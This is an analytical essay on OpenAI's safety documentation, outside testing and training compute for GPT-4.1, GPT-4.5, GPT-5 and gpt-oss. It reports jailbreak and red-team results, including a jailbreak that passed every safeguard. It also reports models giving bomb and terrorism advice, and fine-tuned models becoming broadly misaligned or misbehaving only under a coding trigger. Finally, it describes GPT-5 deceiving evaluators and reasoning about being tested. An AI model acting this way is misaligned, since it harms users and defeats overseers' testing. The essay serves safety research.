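In February, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5 that covered harmful content, hallucinations, bias, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and tests by outside specialists. It did not publish one for GPT-4.1 and had no plans to, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, repeated this reason in its own report.

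OpenAI was using "frontier" in roughly the sense of a 2023 policy post. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that a spokesperson cited the post's plan to concentrate safety testing on models more powerful than anything in the industry. GPT-4.1 clearly didn't meet that standard, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks earlier, scores seven points higher. But GPT-4.5 didn't meet it either, since o1 had already been out for two months and scored five points higher. OpenAI still published a system card for GPT-4.5, so capability cannot explain why it treated the two models differently.

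The spokesperson also pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing models for potentially catastrophic dangers. The framework's new version focuses on releases that might plausibly reach a danger threshold that no existing report covers. According to the dates in Fortune (2025), OpenAI published that version on 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 went on sale.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the revision had quietly dropped an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and mainly wanted OpenAI to be open about the change. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, complained to CyberScoop that OpenAI had marketed GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses,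 so many businesses would switch to it.

These complaints are about different risks. A model probably doesn't need separate testing for whether it can help people make biological weapons if a stronger model with the same safeguards has already passed those tests. A company building a customer-service chatbot has other worries, such as how often the model invents facts or how easily users can talk it out of its instructions. Those depend heavily on post-training, so the company can learn very little about them from knowing that the model is less capable than o3.

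VentureBeat reports that on 14 May 2025, a month after the API release, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users, including free ones. Michelle Pokrass, who led the post-training research, said OpenAI had planned to offer the model only through the API, but users had asked for it in ChatGPT.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then answered the critics. He argued that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations were "substantial" but different from those for frontier models (Windows Report, *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*). He also said that GPT-4.1 built on the safety work done for GPT-4o (Maginative, *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*). The comparison with o3 was correct, but OpenAI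 had not yet released o3 or its system card when GPT-4.1 went on sale.

OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub that day, a web page of test results for its models, and promised to keep it updated. This is an improvement on system cards, which describe a model at launch, because the page can follow the model afterwards. But OpenAI said the page showed only a subset of its results, and Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* noted that the company both runs the tests and chooses what to show.

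According to the Hub, GPT-4.1 avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time on standard harmful requests, 86% on harder ones and 96% on jailbreaks collected from human testers. It scored only 23% on StrongReject, an academic collection of common jailbreak methods. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists 97% for o3 on StrongReject. If OpenAI ran the test the same way both times, GPT-4.1 was far easier to jailbreak than o3, the stronger model.

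That result is stronger evidence for the critics than anything they had in April. Heidecke's argument still has some force for the worst dangers, because a successful jailbreak of GPT-4.1 would yield less expert help than one of o3. But businesses had been building on the API for a month before OpenAI published the figure. OpenAI later moved closer to what the critics wanted. It published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) even though GPT-5.5 Instant was about 18 points below the company's best model.

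### What outside testers found

SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 within weeks of its launch. It set up a chatbot posing as a financial adviser and gave it eleven security rules, covering topics such as data leaks and harmful content. It reused the instructions from its earlier tests of GPT-4o and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic or allow deliberate misuse.

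The experiment's design explains part of the result, because SplxAI had used these instructions with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and needed them to be more explicit. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Writing new instructions from scratch did help, but it took the team four to five hours. The experiment is good evidence that a business could not safely switch models without changing its instructions, but weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 was inherently less safe.

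SplxAI also had a commercial interest, and its later work gives another reason for caution. The firm, by then called SPLX, found that GPT-4o also beat GPT-5, by 97 points to 55 when both had SPLX's strongest protective instructions. Its report recommended the firm's own product for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI, however, reported that GPT-5 was substantially better at resisting misuse. GPT-4o may have been unusually robust in this kind of role, but the firm's tests may instead have suited it.

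Other security companies published scores that are even harder to use. Lakera's *GPT-4.1 Risk Report* (2025) gives the model a risk score of 71.62 on the company's own index. A buyer who doesn't know how that number relates to actual harm can do little with it except compare models within the same index.

The most informative outside test came from Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. In June and early July 2025, the two companies tested each other's public models, and published their findings in parallel that August. In Anthropic's tests, a version of Claude Opus 4 played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Another copy of Claude Opus 4 scored the results, almost always without information about which model it was judging.

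When their standing instructions encouraged it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o helped with plainly harmful requests more often than the team expected. The tested models gave advice on making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 agreed to move a 68-year-old widow's savings into risky products that would roughly triple the adviser's fees. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were also especially likely to encourage simulated users who seemed delusional.

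These findings show what the model will do under pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI had relaxed some of its external safety filters for the exercise, and Bowman and colleagues call the absolute scores meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting scenarios. The team also used software built for Claude, which caused OpenAI's models to make errors when using tools. The team found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned.

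Anthropic had an interest in finding faults, but it reported similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4 and rated o3 as highly as its own models or higher overall. OpenAI (2025) accepted the misuse findings as broadly in line with its own priorities and pointed to improvements in GPT-5. The exercise supports Heidecke over SplxAI on whether GPT-4.1 was less safe than GPT-4o, since both models had much the same weakness, but that weakness was serious.

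OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 through the API without releasing its weights, and academic researchers studied the effects of such training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. Nine days after GPT-4.1's release, Evans (2025) reported a stronger effect in the new model in a talk on the same work, also titled *Emergent Misalignment*.

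The effect also appeared outside OpenAI's models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on insecure code, and trained matched copies on secure code for comparison. It asked the models eight open-ended questions 30 times each and used GPT-4o to score the answers. Alignment fell in all four models after the insecure-code training.

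Ordinary tests can miss the damage. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers mixed the insecure code with examples of good behaviour. Models fine-tuned on the mixture, including GPT-4.1, seemed well behaved on standard questions, but when the instructions mentioned coding, they misbehaved more often the more insecure code the mixture contained. A system card for GPT-4.1 would have described the model OpenAI sold, so customers who fine-tuned it would still have needed to test their own versions.

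## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a stronger model trained with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 161 days later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 17% as much. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. The gap is too big to be noise, since the top of GPT-4.5's confidence interval is 139.4.

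Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each GPT with more compute than the last, and compute grew roughly 100-fold from one whole-number version to the next, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this pattern with GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone, which is 15 times Epoch's estimate for the model's entire training run.

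### How outsiders estimate hidden compute

Meta published the two numbers that determine Llama 3's compute. OpenAI published neither for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as reports about the company's chips and spending. They can estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips running as fast as Meta's would take 110 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations. But each input may be a rumour or a guess, and their errors multiply.

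Prices offer another way to estimate training compute. In a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov described such an estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. The price customers pay and a plausible profit margin suggest how many parameters the model uses for each token. Nesov put this number at 650 billion and used 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the 6*ND* formula.

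Then Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a quarter of the earlier estimate, although Anthropic's prices had not changed. Nesov had mainly revised assumptions about how efficiently the chips run and how much text the model was trained on.

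Estimators can also infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, by finding models with similar scores and known compute. That may be good enough to fill a gap in a table, but forecasters can't then use the estimate to test whether compute predicts scores.

Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-4.5 "likely" and its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", the weaker label. It is more confident about which model used more compute, and says it was very likely GPT-4.5.

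Later evidence supports that order. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's pre-trained models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's graph, except for GPT-4.5. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported losses of 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for o3 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That difference means GPT-4.5 gave the actual next token about 3% more probability on average.

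OpenAI very probably built GPT-5 on a weaker pre-trained model than GPT-4.5. Losses don't measure compute directly, because better training methods also lower them. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artifact. OpenAI did change how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, but it did so before GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so the change should matter little for comparing those two.

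### A forecast that misses by 16 points

Suppose a forecaster had known both compute figures in advance, along with the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Over 161 days, that rate makes each operation worth about 2.2 times as much. GPT-5's effective compute relative to GPT-4.5's would then be:

$$\frac{6.6 \times 10^{25}}{3.8 \times 10^{26}} \times 6^{161/365} \approx 0.17 \times 2.2 \approx 0.38$$

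At the Llama slope of a little over eight ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, this ratio implies a loss of 3.4 points. The forecast for GPT-5 is then about 134, but it scores 150.

The inputs are uncertain, so the table varies them one at a time.

| Assumption | Effective compute relative to GPT-4.5 | Forecast ECI for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's compute figures, sixfold efficiency a year | 0.38 | 134.2 |
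| Fiftyfold efficiency a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' range | 0.98 | 137.5 |
| GPT-5 used three times Epoch's estimate | 1.1 | 138.1 |
| GPT-5 used ten times Epoch's estimate | 3.8 | 142.4 |
| GPT-4.5's compute counts towards GPT-5 as well | 2.6 | 141.0 |

The last row covers the possibility that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 as a teacher. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a claim by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was doing something similar with Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5.

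If GPT-5 used 2.6 times as much compute as Epoch estimates, the forecast would put the two models level, and any more would reverse their predicted order. An error of that size would be unremarkable for a speculative figure. But an error in the estimate could explain the whole gain only if GPT-5 used more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, over 80 times Epoch's figure.

xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates, again speculatively, that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is more than seven times the compute estimated for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scores three points lower.

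The method does much better over a longer period. Starting from the original GPT-4 of March 2023, for which Epoch estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it gives GPT-5 a score of just under 146, four points too low. But it gives GPT-4.5 about 149, 11 points too high. The agreement for GPT-5 is partly circular, because Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold rate from models of the same period. Still, the two results suggest that the average rate is roughly right over two years and that GPT-4.5 lacked much of the improvement.

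*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* doesn't contradict this, although it finds GPT-4.5 on or above a trend fitted to eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released those models within eight months, so the trend measures how much extra compute helps when training methods barely change. GPT-4.5 did fine by that standard, but its compute alone accounts for about 10 of the 11 points it gained over GPT-4, which leaves about one point for two years of better methods.

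### What reasoning training added

GPT-4.5 lacked the most important of those methods, the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. This kind of reinforcement learning then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Because post-training was so small, tripling it required very little extra compute.

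Epoch estimates that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training could instead spend $20 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. Epoch says the factor of ten is rough, comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

A tenfold saving would raise the forecast for GPT-5 from 134 to 142, which is still too low. The effect seems bigger on the ECI, where OpenAI's o1 scores 13 points above the last GPT-4o, although their pre-trained models have almost the same loss, about 0.904. By the Llama slope, a 13-point gain corresponds to about forty times the compute. Adding those points to the forecast gives 147.5. A forecaster could have made this adjustment in February 2025, when both models were already out.

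Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. IT之家 reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The gains in these comparisons include the effects of everything that changed after pre-training, including better data and ordinary fine-tuning, so reasoning probably accounts for somewhat less than the full gain. The ECI also contains many mathematics and programming tests, so a forecaster interested in, say, the quality of fiction should expect a smaller jump.

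Post-training is very effective, but Epoch argues that applying more of it to GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI too long. Reinforcement learning needs suitable tasks, which take time to design, and many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive with a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at programming than its own and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and regarded this as a disaster.

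A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which matters for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Epoch gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it. That argument seems incomplete, because OpenAI would have had to finish post-training the large model before distilling it, and Epoch thinks OpenAI had no time for that.

Epoch expected the shift to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, and after that, scaling it further takes as much compute as scaling pre-training. So Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's published losses fit this prediction, since they start falling again with GPT-5.3 and fall a long way by GPT-6.2. But OpenAI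 has not disclosed the compute, and Pachocki attributes the recent acceleration to long-term research as well as investment in compute.

### Whether GPT-5 was a disappointment

Expectations for major new GPT versions were already falling before GPT-5 was released. According to Understanding AI, The Information reported in late 2024 that Orion had improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

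GPT-5 got a cool reception. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called it uneventful. The author had written most of the piece before the launch and found nothing in it to change. Many users complained that GPT-5 often chose wrongly between a quick model and a reasoning model, a choice ChatGPT users had previously made themselves. Anyone given the quick model for a hard question was not using the model that scores 150. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* described the launch as a product release, consisting of a family of models and a system for choosing between them, rather than a new base model.

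*GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* said that OpenAI botched the launch but that the models were clearly good. It noted that use of OpenAI's models rose afterwards, while people in Washington were quickly concluding that AI would not improve much further. That conclusion was wrong, since GPT-5.5 Pro, released less than nine months after GPT-5, scores almost 12 points higher.

How much improvement people saw from GPT-5 depended on which model they had been using. Subscribers who already had o3 saw a gain of three points, while people who had been using GPT-4o saw a gain of more than 20. Most of that larger gain had been available months earlier in models such as o3.

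GPT-5 was close to the trend when compared with the record releases. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, which implies a gain of 4.3 points between o3 and GPT-5. The actual gain was 2.9. From o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June, the line implies a gain of 2.2 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a model on trend in 2025 could represent faster progress than GPT-4 had.

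Epoch AI also compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3. It used different benchmarks for each comparison, because most tests on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were nearly saturated by 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, o3 already scored 93%. Epoch chose benchmarks that were prominent in each period and were difficult for the older model, then subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's. Both generations showed large gains.

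This comparison is less informative than it looks. Choosing tests that the older model did badly on guarantees room for improvement, and people tend to keep talking about a benchmark while models are still improving on it. A smaller bias probably understates GPT-5's gains. Epoch had no results for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests, so it used later versions, including one from April 2024.

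METR's time horizon is better for this purpose because it puts GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same scale. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first increase took about 33 months and the second took 29, so the horizon doubled about every six months in both periods. GPT-5 disappointed only people who expected a new whole-number version to bring a sudden jump, and OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in o1 and o3.

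### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Anthropic's figures suggest that GPT-5 was not a one-off. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, so a large uncounted post-training run can't explain the low numbers.

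Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used nearly four times that amount. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions, but that Claude Opus 4.8 is probably below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 157.7, 20 points above GPT-4.5.

Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. The main objection is that companies need compute to find those algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites press reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch therefore thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller.

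Some methods can be found only with large experiments. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company with few chips might test it, see almost no benefit and drop it. This is also a reason to be careful with the sixfold average, since the same technique can improve efficiency by very different amounts in runs of different sizes.

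Kaplan accepts much of this and calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two views mostly concern different quantities: the compute in a final training run and a company's total compute. Final-run compute is a poor guide to how capable one company's next model will be, especially when outsiders have to guess the figure. Total compute probably does affect how fast a company's methods improve over several years, but nobody has measured how much slower the improvement would have been with fewer chips.

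Laws usually refer to the compute of a single model. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 and, if Epoch's estimate is right, missed GPT-5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026, and that the change may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

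backslashN draws a more pessimistic conclusion, that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may no longer work. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Both of those numbers are Nesov's guesses, and Anthropic has not published the compute of any individual model.

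## gpt-oss and GPT-5: what outsiders can check with weights and with an API

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Two days later it released GPT-5 without publishing its weights. Because one company documented both kinds of release in the same week and under the same internal safety rules, they make a cleaner comparison than Llama 3 and GPT-4.1, which came from different developers nine months apart.

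### The two documents side by side

The table summarises OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Item | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence | ChatGPT and API |
| Size | 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion used per token | Not disclosed |
| Architecture | Mixture of experts: 36 layers, 128 experts in each, four used per token | Several models and a router that chooses between them; designs not disclosed |
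| Training effort | 2.1 million hours on H100 chips | Not disclosed |
| Training data | Trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, code and general knowledge | Public, partner, user and trainer data; no amounts |
| General capability | Mathematics, science, coding and tool use at three reasoning levels | Mainly factual accuracy, health, languages and coding |
| Biological risk | Below OpenAI's High level, even after retraining | Treated as High, as a precaution |
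| Outside work | Three reviewers of the retraining method; tests by SecureBio | More than 400 testers, several research groups and two governments |

The chip-hours are enough for a rough estimate of training compute. At the rate Meta's chips achieved on Llama 3, about 400 trillion useful operations a second, gpt-oss-120b took:

$$(2.1 \times 10^{6}) \times 3600 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

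By the 6*ND* formula, this would mean about 100 trillion training tokens, which is a lot for a model of this size. OpenAI's chips may have run less efficiently than Meta's, or some of the hours may have gone to reinforcement learning. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The GPT-5 system card contains no figures for a similar estimate.

Neither document describes the training data in much detail. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training text, but it doesn't name the sources for either model. The gpt-oss weights don't help, because nobody can recover a list of training documents from them. So, as with Llama 3, outsiders can't check whether the training data included benchmark questions.

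The capability results overlap on only a few tests. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b got 16.8% right without web access and GPT-5's reasoning model got 55%. Both answered about 95% of the questions, so the gap reflects factual recall rather than caution, and OpenAI would expect better recall from a larger model. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, the two models scored 30.0% and 46.2%.

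Outsiders need OpenAI's settings as well as its tests to reproduce its results. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the low reasoning level and 92.5% at the high one. Anyone can repeat the test at either level. For GPT-5's dangerous-capability tests, OpenAI let the model write at greater length than the API's highest setting allowed, so customers could not reproduce those runs exactly.

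The biggest difference is in biology. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but it applied the safeguards for that level. Automated monitors check conversations with the reasoning model for dangerous biological content, and OpenAI can ban the people responsible. These safeguards work only when OpenAI runs the model. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can run it without them, so OpenAI needed much more confidence that gpt-oss was below the High level.

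Outsiders did far more testing of GPT-5 before its release. METR had three weeks, access to some of the model's reasoning, and answers from OpenAI about how it had trained the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested a version trained not to refuse. The normal version refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tests, so an ordinary customer who ran them would have learned nothing about GPT-5's capability. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI was patching the jailbreak when it published the system card.

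Pre-release access still came late for some purposes. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk from theft of the weights or from use inside OpenAI, the best time to act would already have passed.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review how it estimated the effects of retraining. The reviewers read a draft and some unpublished details, had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent, and explained why it had rejected the other three.

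### Estimating what others could make from the weights

Anyone can train gpt-oss further, so testing it only as released would have missed what it could do after more training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that even safeguards designed to survive retraining have withstood only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them.

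The developer also can't take back weights it has released. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Before releasing weights, a developer therefore has to ask whether it could accept the most dangerous model someone else might make from them.

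Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It might add slightly to the biological capability already available from other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

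The comparison with o3 seems to me the better argument for the release, because the comparison with other open-weight models depends on what competitors have published. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out during OpenAI's study and made gpt-oss look less significant. If every developer could justify a release by pointing to the previous one, total risk could rise a lot in small steps. In this case, though, the comparison with open-weight models probably overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain its competitors.

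A larger worry is that the estimate will go out of date while the weights remain available. The team used OpenAI's best methods from summer 2025 and didn't expect dramatic gains, since gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. That was reasonable given the methods known at the time, but a similar study of GPT-4o in early 2024 would probably have missed the gain that reasoning training brought a few months later.

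OpenAI did not release the retrained models, so nobody else can repeat its tests on them. But researchers can retrain gpt-oss themselves, and if they produced a much more capable model, that would show OpenAI's estimate was too low. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported tests of this kind before release.

### What each form of access allows

An evaluator who has the weights can test exactly the same model now and in ten years. The hardware needn't be expensive by research standards. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-120b's parameters at 4.25 bits each, so the model fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 GB. The same weights can still produce different scores, because gpt-oss performs well only with the conversation format OpenAI trained it on, and the reasoning level and available tools also change the results.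 For others to repeat a test, the evaluator has to publish all of these settings.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity during a test, look for patterns that accompany a behaviour, and alter them to see whether the behaviour changes. This would be useful for a problem that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had with GPT-5. The model acted deceptively in about 4% of Apollo's test runs, half as often as o3. But it also regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests, so Apollo found it hard to tell whether GPT-5 was being honest or trying to pass.

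OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to GPT-5's reasoning for this work. Anyone can read gpt-oss's full reasoning, and someone with the weights could try to suppress its awareness of being tested and rerun the test. The result might not hold for GPT-5.

Some APIs allow retraining, as with GPT-4.1, but the developer decides what training data to accept and can close the service. Someone with the weights can retrain the model without permission. This helps both safety researchers and attackers, and I don't see a way to help only the researchers. Casper and colleagues suggest increasing access in stages, so that the developer can find problems while it can still fix them. For example, OpenAI could have offered gpt-oss through its API for a few months before publishing the weights.

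### When an API model changes or disappears

A product name does not reliably identify the model behind an API or a chat service. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model with one that responded better to users in distress, so anyone who tested "GPT-5 Instant" in September and again in late October tested two different models. Similarly, the o3 scores in GPT-5's system card come from the latest version of o3 and may differ from those OpenAI published when it launched o3.

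Dated snapshots prevent this confusion, but only until the developer withdraws them. Withdrawals are a serious problem for long benchmark series, because evaluators regularly have to correct faulty tasks and add harder ones, then re-test old models to keep the series consistent. METR's revision of its tasks, for example, raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, but METR could re-test fewer than half of its earlier models.

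Suppose a revision raised every model's horizon by 55%, and an evaluator kept the old figures for withdrawn models but used the new ones for the rest. The combined series would contain a false jump of 0.63 doublings, which would look like almost four months of progress at one doubling every six months. Leaving out the withdrawn models avoids the jump but shortens the series.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works better here because it can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. But outsiders can't run new benchmarks on a model that is no longer available, so its score stays about as uncertain as it was. This has been true of GPT-4.5 since OpenAI removed it from the API in July 2025.

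Open-weight models could serve as permanent reference points. An evaluator who runs gpt-oss-120b on both the old and the new version of a benchmark can measure how much the revision changed the score. This works only while the benchmark is neither far too easy nor far too hard for the reference model, so a long series of benchmark versions would need several reference models.

### Shorter documents for point releases

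OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 with the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which is about a fifteenth as long as the GPT-5 card. It covers disallowed content, jailbreaks, image inputs, and conversations about mental health and emotional dependence. It also reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content.

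The addendum contains no scores for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI continued to treat the model as High in biology. It said that tests of near-final versions showed no plausible chance of the model reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, but it did not publish the results. Results on how well the biological monitors work are in the earlier GPT-5 card, where OpenAI reprinted them from tests of an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

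A short document was defensible for GPT-5.1, which scores no higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, but it is harder to defend when a point release brings a real gain. GPT-5.2 scores more than three points above GPT-5, yet OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again describes the safety approach as largely unchanged. Version numbers also don't show how much documentation to expect, since GPT-5.5 received a full card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), while GPT-6.1 Terra received only an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, according to the list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

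System cards also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) added information on API safeguards to GPT-5.5's card the day after publishing it. On the same day, it added a section to GPT-5's card on monitoring that model's reasoning, more than eight months after the launch. Citing a system card as evidence of what the public knew at release therefore requires a dated copy.

### How transparent developers are

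The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about their models. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each developer out of 100, using 100 indicators that cover the resources used to build its flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. The indicators include the amount of training compute and the main sources of licensed data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies. It was still the latest edition in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

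*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average company score of just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, since the team changed the indicators and made several stricter. But companies also became less cooperative. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, and in 2025 only 30% did. Some withheld facts they had previously given, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

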